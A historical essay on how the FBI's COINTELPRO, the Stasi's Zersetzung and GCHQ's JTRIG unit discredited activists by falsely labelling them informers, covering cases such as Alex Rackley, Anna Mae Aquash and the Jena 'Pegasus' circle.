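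The committee estimated that the FBI designed about 28% of its COINTELPRO efforts to set members of a group against one another or to turn possible allies into enemies. That would be about 660 approved actions. The staff based this estimate on summaries that did not always make the purpose clear. The category also includes leaflets mocking a leader as well as false charges of informing, so the number of people the FBI falsely labelled as informers is unknown. But the FBI used false labelling in all five programmes. In July 1968 headquarters sent field offices twelve suggestions for use against the New Left, one of which was to create the impression that leaders were "informants for the Bureau or other law enforcement agencies".

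Huey Newton and Bobby Seale founded the Black Panther Party in Oakland, California, in 1966. Armed members followed police patrols, and the party later ran free breakfasts for children. It was too small to be on the FBI's first list of black targets in August 1967, but a year later the bureau's director, J. Edgar Hoover, called it the greatest threat to the country's internal security. In November 1968 headquarters began asking field offices to submit "imaginative and hard-hitting" proposals against the party every two weeks. According to the Church Committee's *The FBI's Covert Action Program to Destroy the Black Panther Party*, about four in five of the actions the FBI approved against black organisations targeted the Panthers.

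### Making use of coincidences

Most of the false charges began with real events. In early 1969 police arrested a Los Angeles Panther leader and four other members, then released the four. FBI headquarters authorised a rumour that the leader was "the last to be released" because he had agreed to give the police information. An anonymous caller then told the leader that a rival in the party had caused his arrest. Police have reason to hold a leader longer than his followers, so his late release was hardly evidence of a deal. Releasing him first would have looked at least as suspicious.

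In New York, Panthers already suspected their chapter's chairman of informing because police had arrested another member for possessing weapons. The FBI sent anonymous letters calling the chairman "the fink" who had told the police about the guns. The letters went to the party's state headquarters, the arrested member's wife, and a member of the Congress of Racial Equality, a civil rights organisation. If the three had compared notes, they would have found that they had all received the same warning. The letters also gave the chairman's home address, so anyone who wanted to retaliate would have known where to find him.

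A case from New Jersey shows how the FBI could protect a source in the same way. The FBI found a fugitive by tapping a telephone call from a woman in the party leadership. After the arrest, it wrote to the fugitive's half-brother in a deliberately clumsy scrawl, claiming that the woman had sold the fugitive to the police to pay her rent and asking why nobody bothered her child for selling the party newspaper at school. If the Panthers had investigated, they might have correctly found that she knew where the fugitive was and that the FBI had learned it through her, although she was loyal. Blaming her also gave them a reason not to suspect that the telephone was tapped.

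The San Diego draft counsellor, whom activists "completely ostracized" after an informer's remark, had been near two arrests by chance. Coincidences like these are more common than they seem. Suppose a group of 40 loyal members suffers ten arrests, and each member has a one-in-ten chance of having been nearby shortly before any given arrest. The chance that a particular member was near at least two of them is

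1 − 0.9¹⁰ − 10 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹ ≈ 26%

On average, between ten and eleven of the 40 will therefore have a suspicious record. These numbers are invented, but a group in this position would see only the one record that somebody pointed out. Its members would need to ask how many others had been near two arrests, and few people ask that when they have just heard a name.

The FBI sometimes staged incidents to make activists look like informers, and sometimes used incidents that happened by chance. At the University of South Carolina, a local police officer picked up two members of an antiwar committee, supposedly to question them about drugs. As arranged, the police radio operator then told the officer that the head of their committee had just telephoned, wanted him to contact her, and had said he had her number. In North Carolina, a newspaper photograph showed the state's most influential Panther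 talking to a policeman near the scene of a shoot-out. The FBI posted it to the party's headquarters in Oakland with a note reading "I think this is two pigs oinking", supposedly from a woman in the party who was known to dislike him.

### Interviews that people were meant to notice

The FBI could also spread suspicion without lying to anyone. In October 1970 it told fourteen field offices to simultaneously interview contacts of members of the Revolutionary Union, a Maoist group separate from the Panthers. It wanted these contacts to believe that the group was "infiltrated by informants on a high level". Someone could dismiss a single visit as routine, but if people in other cities reported visits on the same day, the obvious inference was that the FBI had the group's list of contacts, probably from someone near the top. The FBI could equally have compiled the list from a wiretap or by watching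 who met whom.

The Church Committee thought that open interviews could disrupt a group more than anonymous letters, because people can dismiss a letter as the work of a crank. One field office reported that its interviews of Panthers had stirred up jealousy and that the party had purged several people who fell under suspicion. The Los Angeles office claimed that similar interviews had halved the membership of US, a rival black nationalist group led by Ron Karenga. The office probably overstated the drop, since field offices earned credit for results.

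### Letters between Oakland and Algiers

By 1970 Newton was in a California prison, and Eldridge Cleaver, who had fled the United States in 1968, ran the party's international section in Algiers. In March 1970 the FBI sent Cleaver an anonymous letter claiming that the leaders in California were trying to undercut him. Cleaver guessed that Connie Matthews, the party's representative in Scandinavia, had written it, and the letter led him to expel three of the party's international representatives.

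The FBI then used his mistake in another letter written as if from Matthews, this time telling David Hilliard, the party's chief of staff in Oakland, that Cleaver had "tripped out". The FBI's attaché in Paris had orders to hold the letter until Matthews passed through the city on her way back from Algiers, so that she could plausibly have posted it there.

This time the Panthers checked whether the letters were real. In May Cleaver telephoned Oakland and spoke to several people, including Matthews, who discussed "those letters" with Hilliard. Elbert Howard, the editor of the party newspaper, had apparently taken copies of Hilliard's letter to Algiers, where he and Cleaver could compare it with the earlier one. Some leaders suspected the CIA or the FBI, while others suspected Panthers in Paris. Within a few weeks, the FBI believed that suspicion had settled on the party's own members in Europe.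 Matthews could deny writing the letters, and a comparison could show that one person had probably written both, but neither would identify that person. The people most likely to know the party's business were other Panthers, so the FBI's forgery could do damage even after its readers decided it was false.

Agents in Los Angeles saw an opportunity in the "distance and lack of personal contact between Newton and Cleaver". In December 1970, after a disappointing party convention in Washington, several field offices sent both men fake complaints. The invented writers were a black student at Columbia University, several white revolutionaries, and a "Lawrence Thomas" of Students for a Democratic Society, the main organisation of the student left. Cleaver could not talk to delegates in person, so discontent would have looked widespread to him. In February 1971 headquarters gave 29 field offices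 eight days to propose ways of disrupting the party further.

One letter that month warned Newton's brother Melvin that Cleaver's followers planned to have Newton killed. It was so specific that Melvin thought someone inside the party must have written it, and Newton concluded that there was an informer among the leadership. In this instance, at least, the FBI knew the details because it was tapping Newton's telephone and the headquarters' lines.

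On 26 February Cleaver criticised the leadership on television, and Newton expelled him and the whole Algiers section. A month later the FBI declared the operation a success and chose new targets, including Hilliard, Howard and Bobby Rush of Chicago. It picked Hilliard because he held a key position at the party's headquarters. Howard and Rush had needed to declare their loyalty to Newton in the party newspaper, so the FBI reasoned that they must already be under some suspicion.

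The quarrel between Newton and Cleaver had causes other than the FBI's letters. Newton wanted the party to concentrate on community work, while Cleaver favoured armed struggle, and Newton was already expelling members who criticised him. FBI headquarters thought its letters only partly explained his behaviour. But the two men could not easily meet, and the letters dealt with subjects on which they already distrusted each other. "We did not know who to believe about what," Kathleen Cleaver, a party leader and Eldridge Cleaver's wife, told the Church Committee in 1976. In the spring of 1971, Robert Webb, who had sided with Cleaver, and Samuel Napier, who ran the distribution of Newton's newspaper, were shot dead. Party members blamed the opposing faction for each death. It is impossible to know whether either man would have lived if the FBI had sent no letters.

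### The party's purges

The Panthers had good reason to look for informers. William O'Neal, the head of security in the Chicago chapter, worked for the FBI. Rush later told the committee's staff that in April 1969 O'Neal had sent armed Panthers to confront the Blackstone Rangers, a heavily armed street gang. According to Rush, O'Neal told them that the Rangers had shot a Panther and insisted that they retaliate. The committee could not confirm this account. If it is true, O'Neal was an agent provocateur as well as an informer.

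By January 1969 Seale was purging the party, and those expelled included members it took for police informers. On 30 January FBI headquarters told field offices to use the purge to spread suspicion about senior party officials. Because the party was already expelling people, it needed less persuading to expel more. The party newspaper also denounced alleged traitors by name, which gave the FBI a way to open its forged letters. In one, an invented prisoner in Washington said he had read in the paper about a man in Texas who had betrayed the party. This had reminded him of a local Panther leader who had once shared his cell, and whom two men in suits had taken away for a couple of hours.

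In San Diego, agents made anonymous calls to Panther leaders naming other members as "police agents", while FBI informers in the chapter spread the same rumour. A group of Panthers then accused three members of working for the police. In March 1969 the field office boasted that one of the three had fled the city in fear for his life. A year later the chapter no longer existed, and the FBI targeted a former member who hoped to lead a new one. Headquarters approved anonymous notes to people in the city's black community that called this person a police informer.

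It isn't known how many of the people the Panthers expelled were informers. O'Neal kept his position in Chicago.

### What the FBI knew about the danger

George Moore, who headed the FBI section responsible for the programmes against black organisations and the Klan, testified to the committee in November 1975. He agreed that falsely labelling someone an informer was "a serious thing", but said that as far as he knew nobody had died because of it. When asked whether this was luck or planning, he answered, "Oh, it just happened that way, I am sure."

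Moore could speak only for what he knew, and the FBI did not usually investigate what happened to its targets afterwards. Its files contain at least one warning sign, the report of the San Diego man who fled. In another San Diego case, the FBI told police that "sex orgies" were taking place at Panther headquarters, and the police used two old traffic warrants to get inside. The field office reported that other members had "severely beaten up" the woman who opened the door to the police, and claimed this was a "direct result" of the raid. The FBI had not called her an informer, so the case does not contradict Moore, but her comrades apparently beat her because they thought she had helped the police.

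Other FBI witnesses testified that they did not approve false charges when they had information that a group was actually killing suspected informers, but the files undermine that defence. In November 1968 an informer had told the Los Angeles office that Panther headquarters wanted a member killed because he was an infiltrator from the group US. In February 1971 FBI headquarters turned down a proposal to label an imprisoned Panther a "pig informer", because the label might get the prisoner killed. It noted in the same letter that the party had murdered two members whom it suspected of being informers. The next month it approved two similar proposals, from its Washington and Charlotte offices. The Charlotte proposal was the photograph from North Carolina.

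Frederick Schwarz, the committee's chief counsel, made a stronger charge about another tactic, inflaming quarrels between violent groups. In the hearing published as the Church Committee's *Intelligence Activities* (1975), he said the FBI had made decisions "to risk the death of suspect individuals" by doing this. The clearest example was the feud between the Panthers and US, whose members killed four Panthers. San Diego agents sent out insulting cartoons in the name of US, some of them just as the two local groups were meeting to settle their differences. The agents later took credit for the fighting that followed. The committee's staff could not trace any particular act of violence in the feud to a particular FBI action. The Office of Justice Programs (1992), part of the US Justice Department, was less cautious in summarising a history of all five programmes, writing that the operations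 "even resulted in a number of deaths".

### Alex Rackley

Paul Bass and Douglas Rae's *Murder in the Model City* describes how four Panthers left New Haven, Connecticut, in a borrowed Buick on the night of 20 May 1969. One of them was Alex Rackley, a young member of the New York chapter. The National Archives' *Ericka Huggins (January 5, 1948)* records that members of the New Haven chapter had interrogated and tortured him because they believed he was an FBI informer. Police later obtained a tape of Ericka Huggins, one of the chapter's leaders, questioning him. Four months earlier, members of the US Organization had killed Panthers including her husband, John.

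Warren Kimbro shot Rackley that night. Kimbro pleaded guilty to second-degree murder and served more than four years in prison, according to the Yale Daily News. George Sams, who had taken a leading part in the interrogation, also pleaded guilty. A jury convicted Lonnie McLucas, the fourth man in the car. He received a 15-year sentence, according to an archivist's note to the Black Panther Party's *Panther Trial News, No. 4, July 27, 1970* (1970). Prosecutors also tried Huggins and Seale. Seale had spoken at Yale hours before the killing, and Sams claimed that Seale had ordered it. Their jury could not agree on a verdict, and the judge dismissed the charges in 1971.

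The courts established who killed Rackley and that his killers took him for an informer, but not where that belief came from. The case for blaming the FBI is circumstantial. Headquarters had told its offices in January to spread suspicion in the party, and in March the FBI had sent the letters about the New York chairman, who led Rackley's chapter. But those letters accused the chairman, not Rackley. The members also had other reasons to be afraid, because in April New York prosecutors had charged 21 Panthers with conspiracy in a case that relied on undercover police officers who had joined the chapter. That real infiltration could have set off a search for informers without any forged letter. Some supporters of the defendants in the Rackley case came to believe that Sams was a government agent, but nobody has proved it.

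According to iiab.live's *Alex Rackley*, a police informer in Panther circles recognised Rackley's photograph after the body was found and reported having seen him being tortured. Whether the informer could have warned the police in time is a separate question from who started the rumour, as it was with Stakeknife in Northern Ireland.

The FBI kept spreading false rumours about informers after the murder. Police raided Kimbro's home two days after it and the case was soon national news, so FBI headquarters knew that some Panthers would kill a suspected informer. In July 1969 headquarters approved the letter blaming the New Jersey woman for the fugitive's arrest, and agents left leaflets near a Panther conference in Oakland that accused Donald Freed, a white writer who raised support for the party, of being a police informer. In November FBI headquarters approved a call to Panther headquarters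 about the party's chairman in Kansas City, who had gone to Washington to tell a Senate subcommittee about an alleged transfer of police guns to a retired general. The caller was to claim that the Senate committee was paying the chairman and that he would return to tell it everything about the party's operations in Kansas City. The FBI made at least three more false accusations in 1970 and 1971.

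### Anna Mae Aquash

A month after Moore testified, members of the American Indian Movement (AIM), a militant Native American organisation, killed Anna Mae Aquash, a Mi'kmaq woman from Nova Scotia who had joined in the early 1970s. AIM had discovered in March 1975 that Douglass Durham, its head of security, was an FBI informer. In June two FBI agents died in a shoot-out with AIM members on the Pine Ridge reservation in South Dakota, and the FBI began questioning anyone who might know about it. It arrested Aquash in September, and she was soon released on bail. Some of her comrades took her quick release as a sign that she had made a deal, whereas in Los Angeles the FBI had presented a late release as evidence of one.

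In December several AIM members took her from a house in Denver to South Dakota, where they questioned her and one of them shot her. A rancher found her body in February 1976. The first doctor to examine it missed the bullet wound and concluded that she had died of exposure. This mistake convinced many activists that the government was hiding something.

It took almost thirty years to convict anyone. In 2004 a federal jury found Arlo Looking Cloud guilty of murder for his part in the killing. In 2010 a South Dakota jury convicted John Graham of felony murder, a killing during another serious crime, in this case kidnapping, but acquitted him of premeditated murder. Thelma Rios admitted helping with the kidnapping. Another jury acquitted Richard Marshall, whom prosecutors had accused of supplying the gun.

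Witnesses at the trials described AIM members discussing whether Aquash was an informer, but the juries did not have to decide who started the rumour. Some activists think that Durham spread it before AIM exposed him, or that agents encouraged it when they questioned her and let her go. The FBI had the means and had done such things before. Although COINTELPRO formally ended in April 1971, headquarters told field offices that they could still propose individual actions, and the Church Committee found three later operations of the same type. But the activists who blame the FBI have not produced a document or a witness showing that it accused Aquash. The FBI did not say until after her death that she had never worked for it. AIM members had recently discovered that the man in charge of their security was an informer, and they could have wrongly concluded on their own that Aquash was one too.

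## East Germany, 1976 to 1989: the Stasi's Zersetzung

The FBI formally ended COINTELPRO in 1971. In 1976 the Stasi, East Germany's Ministry for State Security, set out similar methods in a standing order. Its college taught officers the psychology behind them.

Before the Stasi used the word *Zersetzung* for these methods, psychological warfare units had used it for wearing down enemy soldiers' morale, according to *Zersetzung*, a text from the eyewitness-history project Zeitzeugen Brandenburg. Nazi courts could punish people who doubted the "final victory" for *Wehrkraftzersetzung*, or undermining the armed forces.

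### Why the Stasi turned away from arrests

In its first decades, the Stasi usually arrested people it considered enemies, and did so quickly and openly. This became awkward in the 1970s, when Erich Honecker, leader of the ruling Socialist Unity Party, wanted other countries to recognise East Germany. The government signed a treaty with West Germany in 1972, joined the United Nations, and in 1975 signed the Helsinki Final Act, which committed it to respect human rights. Embassies and foreign press offices opened in East Berlin, so Western reporters could now easily hear about arrests.

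The party still wanted to suppress its critics, but with less publicity. Zersetzung often replaced prosecution, according to Stasi-Mediathek, the Stasi archive's online document collection. Jürgen Fuchs, a writer whom the Stasi arrested in 1976 and later forced to leave for the West, called Zersetzung "quiet terror". The Stasi continued to arrest people, and it combined arrest with Zersetzung in its best documented attempt to make a loyal critic look like an informer.

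### Directive 1/76

In January 1976, Erich Mielke, the minister for state security, issued Directive 1/76, which regulated "operational cases", the Stasi's secret investigations of a person or group. Officers began with what the Stasi called starting material, much of it from informers. In *Stasi-Richtlinien (1976)*, Mielke told unit heads to gather this material above all where enemies could do the greatest harm, and to decide when they had checked enough of it to open a case.

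A case normally began with suspicion of a crime, but in East Germany "public disparagement" of the state was a crime. Stasi officers registered the case and made inquiries about the suspect's family, friends and colleagues. They then wrote a plan of measures, giving each task a deadline and a responsible officer. A case could end in prosecution, Zersetzung or the suspect's recruitment as an informer, or the officers could drop it.

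Mielke told officers to use Zersetzung particularly when they had found evidence of a crime but the leadership, for political reasons, did not want a trial. They could also use it alongside arrests to break up a group, or as prevention before anyone had committed an offence. The head of a main department or regional administration had to approve each plan. Plans against groups or prominent people needed approval from Mielke or one of his deputies.

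The directive recommended damaging a person's reputation by mixing true, verifiable claims with others that were "untrue, credible, irrefutable". A false accusation of informing was credible in East Germany because so many people did inform, and the accused could hardly refute it.

The directive also listed methods that officers had found effective. Several of them affected trust inside a group:

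- **Rumours.** Officers could spread rumours about particular members.
- **Photographs.** They could use compromising pictures of meetings that had taken place or that they had staged, which made an innocent acquaintance look like a secret contact.
- **Leaks.** They could let information slip on purpose, or pretend that someone had uncovered a Stasi operation. As in Wilaya III, the group would then believe that it had found a secret by itself.
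- **Summonses.** They could have state offices call people in, for reasons that were either believable or not. If the reason was unbelievable, friends would wonder what the person had really been doing there.

### Jena, 1976: the man left at liberty

The Stasi's office in Jena kept a case called "Pegasus" on a circle of young critics of the government that included Siegfried Reiprich. The officers planned to spread word that Reiprich was a Stasi informer, and the events of November 1976 gave them an opportunity.

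That month the government took away the citizenship of Wolf Biermann, a dissident songwriter who was on tour in West Germany, and people in Jena protested. The Stasi arrested several people from the Pegasus case. According to Zeitzeugen Brandenburg, it deliberately did not arrest Reiprich or even call him in for questioning. Interrogators told the prisoners or hinted that he had given evidence against them.

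The authorities later deported the prisoners without trial to the West, where some of them publicly discussed their suspicion of Reiprich. The rumour disappeared completely only after the Stasi's files opened to readers, about fifteen years later.

The prisoners' several pieces of evidence against Reiprich all came from one Stasi office. He was free, nobody had questioned him, and more than one prisoner had heard from an interrogator that he had talked. When the prisoners compared notes in the West, their agreement did not independently confirm that he had talked. They could not easily question Reiprich because he was still in East Germany.

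Being spared arrest was weak evidence that Reiprich was an informer, because police sometimes arrest their own informers, as the Okhrana did with Veretsky. But he could only answer that he did not know why the Stasi had left him alone. The Stasi created the coincidence in Jena itself, whereas the FBI in Los Angeles had exploited a Panther leader's late release. The arrests and deportations probably did more than the rumour to break up the circle, but the rumour outlasted them and divided people whom the Stasi could no longer arrest.

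### Two Berlin groups

Files on two groups in East Berlin record more of the Stasi's everyday work. Both sets of files show how it used rumours, forged messages and real informers together, though neither contains a clear instance of officers calling a loyal member an informer.

In October 1981, a peace circle started meeting in a Protestant parish in Pankow, in the north of East Berlin. According to Stasi-Mediathek's *Abschlußbericht zum OV "Virus"*, the final report on the Stasi's case against the circle, it soon grew from about 15 members to between 35 and 40. One of its public events, on 6 May 1983, drew 350 people. The Stasi had opened the case in September 1982, and by August 1983 its officers had a plan to make the meetings less attractive.

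Stasi-Mediathek's *Plan zur Zersetzung zum OV "Virus"* reproduces this plan. The officers wanted 25 to 30 Stasi students, almost as many as the circle had members, to attend its meetings in six teams of five and argue for the government's views. They expected the arguments to put the circle's leaders on the defensive and other visitors to stop coming. Each team would have a leader, receive instructions before every meeting, and write a report afterwards.

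The officers also planned to damage the marriage of the pastor active in the circle. One informer was to tell her husband "man to man" about an alleged affair. Another, posing as a Jehovah's Witness, was to visit mainly elderly parishioners, denounce the pastor as an adulteress and show them photographs. The officers hoped the parishioners would ask the church authorities to investigate the accusations.

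Faked photographs circulated in the parish and unsettled people. Four weeks later the pastor reported the matter to the police. An independent police force might have found out who made the pictures, but on the Stasi's instructions the police summoned her friends, relatives and even strangers for questioning, so many more people heard the rumour and saw the authorities apparently taking it seriously. The police refused to let her withdraw her complaint and only dropped the inquiry months later, without a result.

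The circle almost stopped its work. But in autumn 1989, when mass protests brought down the government, its most active members reappeared in other groups and movements.

The other group was a cabaret called Die Wühlmaus ("The Vole"). Its members, about ten young people, had founded a peace group in 1983 that failed within months, and in 1984 they began performing political sketches in churches. Stasi-Unterlagen-Archiv's *„Zersetzung“*, a school edition, describes the Stasi's 615-sheet file on them, which runs from an opening report in June 1984, through plans in 1985 and 1987, to a final report in December 1987. BStU's *„Zersetzung“* reproduces the final report, which names five informers who worked on the case.

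One of them, code-named "Roland", joined the cabaret. In March 1987 the Stasi planned to stop a performance in Dresden by sending a telegram in the name of the church's deacon saying it was cancelled. The Stasi had already prevented a performance in Leipzig with a similar cancellation. "Roland" knew the telegram was forged, but had orders to travel to Dresden if the telegram did not reach him in time, presumably because an unsuspecting member would have done so.

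In April "Roland" reported that another member, Matthias Lydike, intended to refuse military service and wait for the police at his parents' parish house, where friends would photograph the arrest with a telephoto lens for the underground magazine *Grenzfall*. The Stasi arranged for nobody to arrest him. Instead, the army recruiting office would summon Lydike about two days later and find a politically acceptable excuse to cancel his call-up. The officers' first concern was to keep "Roland" from being exposed, as he had already said that work would keep him away on the day.

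The final report lists the events that officers believed had destroyed the group. The army had called up some members, and one had moved to West Berlin. The Stasi had recruited another as an informer. In two conversations, officers had fed a member information that deepened differences within the group, especially between Benn Roolf and Peter Grimm. In September 1987 the members decided to disband.

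Officers writing a final report had reason to take credit for a success, as FBI field offices did, and a group of people in their early twenties might have split up on its own. But conscription and emigration clearly removed members, and the authorities controlled both. The success was also limited, since according to the same report five former members were still active in other peace and environmental groups, and the officers opened new files on three people.

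### The labour it took

By 1989 the Stasi had about 91,000 full-time employees, the most in its history, or roughly one for every 180 inhabitants. According to Stasi-Mediathek, it also had about 189,000 informers that year, and around 620,000 people informed for it between 1950 and 1989. Most informers had ideological motives, fewer did it for money, and fewer still were blackmailed.

Historians dispute the figure of 189,000. The Stasi used the term "unofficial collaborator" broadly, to include people who mainly provided flats or addresses for secret meetings, as well as "social collaborators for security", who were often openly loyal to the state. In 2013 the historian Ilko-Sascha Kowalczuk argued for a figure of about 110,000, chiefly by leaving these categories out. The dispute is partly about who counts as an informer, since someone who lent the Stasi a room may never have reported on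 a friend.

The Stasi concentrated its informers on the people it feared, so the national total, whichever number is right, is a poor guide to an opposition group's chance of containing one. About 3,900 informers were in a category for those in direct contact with supposed enemies, and five informed on one small cabaret. If the Stasi had spread 189,000 informers evenly, one for every 89 people, a group of ten would have had about an 11% chance of containing at least one. With 110,000, the chance would have been about 6%.

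Most of the Stasi's staff did not work on dissidents. The branch responsible for churches, culture and the opposition had almost 1,500 full-time employees nationwide in 1989. Its headquarters had 461 employees and was running 31 operational cases that autumn, or about 15 employees per case, though they also had other duties.

Zersetzung was hard to standardise. In a thesis at the Stasi's college, Pechmann (1986) wrote that there was "no recipe" for it, because each measure depended on the material officers had, the situation and the target's personality. Officers had to find out what a particular husband or parish would believe, which limited how many people the Stasi could target. Generative AI could now reduce that labour. In 2007 Saxony's commissioner for the Stasi files estimated that Zersetzung had done lasting damage to about 5,000 people, but nobody can calculate the number precisely.

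### Templin, Böhme and Schnur

Wolfgang Templin informed for the Stasi as a young man in the early 1970s. In the mid-1970s he stopped by telling friends about it, which made him useless as a secret source. He later became one of East Germany's leading human rights activists, and the Stasi named its case against him "Verräter" ("Traitor").

Templin's past made him an obvious target for the mixture of true and false claims that the directive recommended. Anyone could truthfully say that he had worked for the Stasi, then add the lie that he still did. But Templin had already told his friends about that work, so hearing of it from someone else would not have made them believe the lie.

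The Stasi also harassed Templin by answering classified advertisements in his name. For weeks, strangers came to his home to buy or sell things, each believing that he had made the best offer. Private advertisements mattered in a country with constant shortages, and many of the visitors were furious. Templin calmed them down and asked for the postcards he had supposedly written. As his collection grew, he could more easily convince the next visitor that somebody was playing a trick on them all.

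Then carriers announced deliveries of live chicks, and detectives called because of the apparent scale of his trading. Templin went public, the West German magazine *Der Spiegel* reported the affair, and the Stasi stopped. The Stasi had left him with physical evidence, dozens of cards that he had not written. Reiprich had no similar evidence, because the rumour about him rested on remarks in interrogation rooms and the fact that nobody had arrested him.

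While the Stasi was harassing Templin, it had real informers in trusted positions. One was Wolfgang Schnur, a lawyer who defended conscientious objectors and dissidents and held offices in the Protestant church. He had informed since the 1960s. In early 1988 he represented the theatre director Freya Klier and her husband, the singer Stephan Krawczyk, after their arrest, and they agreed to leave for West Germany. Klier later accused him of hiding from them how many people were protesting for their release.

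Ibrahim Böhme, who had also informed for the Stasi since the 1960s, was active in the same human rights circles as Templin. In October 1989 he helped found the East German Social Democratic Party and soon became its leader. Schnur led another new party, Democratic Awakening. Both sought high office in the free election of March 1990, and some people expected Böhme to become prime minister.

Schnur resigned a few days before the vote, after evidence of his work for the Stasi came out. Böhme stepped down soon after the vote, when *Der Spiegel* reported similar accusations. Both men had denied the accusations, but Schnur then confessed, and in 1996 a Berlin court convicted him over information he had passed on about Klier and Krawczyk. Böhme denied them until he died in 1999, although the poet Reiner Kunze had found Böhme's reports in his own Stasi file and published extracts in 1990.

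Betrayal on this scale makes every accusation more plausible. With two informers among 50 members, a denunciation with a likelihood ratio of 10 left only a 29% chance that it was true. If two of just ten members are informers, the same denunciation leaves a chance of

(0.2 × 10) ÷ (0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1) ≈ 71%

Even a worthless denunciation, with a ratio of 1, leaves the chance at 20%. Members of such a group would be right to think someone among them was probably reporting, but they could still easily suspect the wrong person.

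### Working in the open

Some East German activists concluded that they could not keep informers out and should give them less to reveal. The Initiative for Peace and Human Rights, which Templin helped to found in the mid-1980s, worked independently of the church and published statements with its members' names and addresses. Peter Grimm, from the cabaret, was among its early spokesmen. Informers could still report on the group's quarrels and plans, but its membership was already public.

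Openness also made arrests more damaging to the government, which was the aim of Lydike's plan with the photographers. But "Roland" warned the Stasi in advance, so the government could avoid the arrest that would have drawn publicity. Publicity worked better for Templin because the Stasi had already acted and he had the postcards.

Most opposition groups met in churches, which had some freedom to run their own affairs after an agreement in 1978. The churches gave the groups a public space but did not protect them from informers. Anyone could attend the Pankow circle's meetings, including Stasi students with prepared arguments. Openness could also do little to help with matters that had to be private. Klier and Krawczyk, for example, needed to speak frankly to their lawyer, who was an informer.

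### Trust after the Stasi

Economists have tried to measure how this surveillance affected trust. Simply comparing places with many informers to places with few would be misleading, because the Stasi may have recruited more people where the population was already discontented or distrustful.

*The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2021) dealt with this by using the way the Stasi was organised. Each East German district had its own Stasi administration, and some recruited more heavily than others. Two neighbouring counties on either side of a district border could therefore be similar in most respects but have different numbers of informers. The paper combined comparisons at these borders with an instrumental variable, a statistical method that uses only the part of a difference that comes from an outside cause, in this case the Stasi administration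 a county belonged to.

In its simplest form, the calculation for counties A and B is

effect of one more informer per 1,000 people = (trust in A − trust in B) ÷ (informers per 1,000 in A − informers per 1,000 in B)

One study found that a higher density of Stasi informers reduced trust in other people and in institutions. It also found that this effect persisted after German reunification in 1990.

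An earlier version, *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (2016), also found that heavily watched counties had less social activity, less self-employment, higher unemployment and more emigration through the 1990s and 2000s. The emigration makes the result on trust harder to interpret. If trusting people were more likely to move away, average trust would have fallen even if nobody had become less trusting.

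The method also assumes that nothing else that affects trust changed at the district border. This is plausible but not certain, since districts had their own party leaders and economic plans. East Germany abolished the districts in 1990, so later policy is less likely to have followed the same borders.

The study measures the density of informers, not the effect of false accusations. Its trust data also date from after 1990, when people were discovering who had informed on them. Counties with more informers presumably had more of these discoveries, so some of the lost trust may come from learning the truth rather than from living under surveillance.

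### Opening the files

In December 1989 citizens began occupying the Stasi's regional offices, partly to stop officers destroying documents. A law of 20 December 1991 let people read what the Stasi had collected about them and ask for the real names behind informers' code names. By May 1995 researchers alone had made 2,000 applications, according to *Aktenlage* (Henke and Engelmann, 1995).

Many people who read their Stasi files looked first for the informers. The poet Sarah Kirsch wanted to know "which pig" was hiding behind the name Hölderlin, according to bpb, Germany's federal agency for civic education. The activist Ulrike Poppe was dismayed by how detailed and committed some reports were. Vera Wollenberger, a peace activist in Pankow, learned that her husband had informed on her.

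The Stasi's files are much better evidence than the documents police planted on opposition groups, because Stasi officers wrote them for other officers and did not expect the targets to read them. The FBI, by contrast, wrote its forged report for Albertson's comrades to find. Henke and Engelmann note that the ministry needed accurate information to function, and that its leaders constantly complained about the quality of what informers supplied.

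Officers could still be wrong or see what they expected to see. The final report on the Pankow peace circle contains an allegation that the group planned terrorist acts, which is hard to believe of a group that held discussions in a parish church. In April 1987 one informer reported that Lydike would refuse military service and another reported that he would begin it, yet the officers described both as honest and reliable.

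The word "informer" in a file also needs checking. Catholic bishops appointed priests and others to talk to state officials on the church's behalf, and the Stasi registered some of them as unofficial collaborators. The historian Bernd Schäfer argued that the Stasi used this label too freely, since the bishops knew about the conversations. Henke and Engelmann thought that Schäfer underestimated the officers' skill, and that only checking the files against the church's own records could show whether particular contacts had gone further.

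The files are also incomplete. The Stasi's central database, which held records on 1.32 million people, was destroyed in March 1990 on the orders of the Round Table, where the old government and the opposition negotiated the transition. The foreign intelligence branch destroyed most of its own files. A card or report that names someone as an informer can be strong evidence, but the absence of one is therefore much weaker evidence of innocence.

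Checks for Stasi work also went on for decades. Brandenburg's state parliament, the Landtag, voted only in January 2010 for the law under which it examined its sitting members, and its final report (*Abschlussbericht*) came out in 2012.

Reiprich was fortunate that the Stasi had written down its plan to spread the story that he was an informer, because such a plan would be hard to explain if he really had been one. Someone whose friends became suspicious without the Stasi's involvement would have no such plan to show them, only the absence of an informer's file.

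## Britain, 2010 to 2014: GCHQ's plans for discrediting people online

Britain's plans for discrediting people online became public through secret documents that Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, gave to journalists in 2013. Some of the documents described the Joint Threat Research Intelligence Group (JTRIG), a unit of GCHQ, the British agency that intercepts communications. GCHQ had kept the unit's existence secret.

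JTRIG spied on people online and also tried to influence or disrupt them, and GCHQ called this second kind of work "effects". *Behavioural Science Support for JTRIG's Effects and Online HUMINT Operations* (Dhami, 2015) reports that the unit had about 120 staff in March 2011. The psychologist Mandeep Dhami wrote the report for the government after interviewing 22 JTRIG staff and seven GCHQ colleagues, and it leaked four years later. NBC News' *The Snowden Files* reproduces slides from a secret 2012 conference, with the presenter's notes. GCHQ's *The Art of Deception* (2014) is a 52-page training presentation, also from 2012.

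Dhami and the GCHQ presenters were writing for officials and allied agencies, so they had no reason to frighten activists by inventing methods. But conference presenters have some reason to exaggerate their unit's successes, as FBI field offices did.

### What the slides taught

One conference slide listed ways to "discredit a target": luring the person into a compromising meeting, changing the photographs on their social media pages, writing a blog in the name of an invented victim, and messaging their colleagues, neighbours and friends. The Intercept (2014), which published the training presentation, reported that JTRIG's methods also included posting material online and falsely attributing it to someone else.

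The Stasi's 1976 directive had recommended comparable methods, including rumours and staged photographs. Accusations from an invented victim are especially hard to answer because the accused cannot confront someone who does not exist. Altered photographs would probably make the target suspect people close enough to know a password. The GCHQ presenter wrote that altering photographs could take "paranoia" to "a whole new level".

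The training presentation drew on psychology, sociology, anthropology and other subjects. It covered trust and obedience, as well as what holds a group together, such as shared beliefs, and what pulls it apart, such as existing rivalries. FBI agents had exploited an existing rivalry in 1970, when they wrote to Newton and Cleaver about subjects on which the two men already disagreed. RealKM, a publication on knowledge management, called the slides "rather light on practical guidance" and compared them to a student's summer project.

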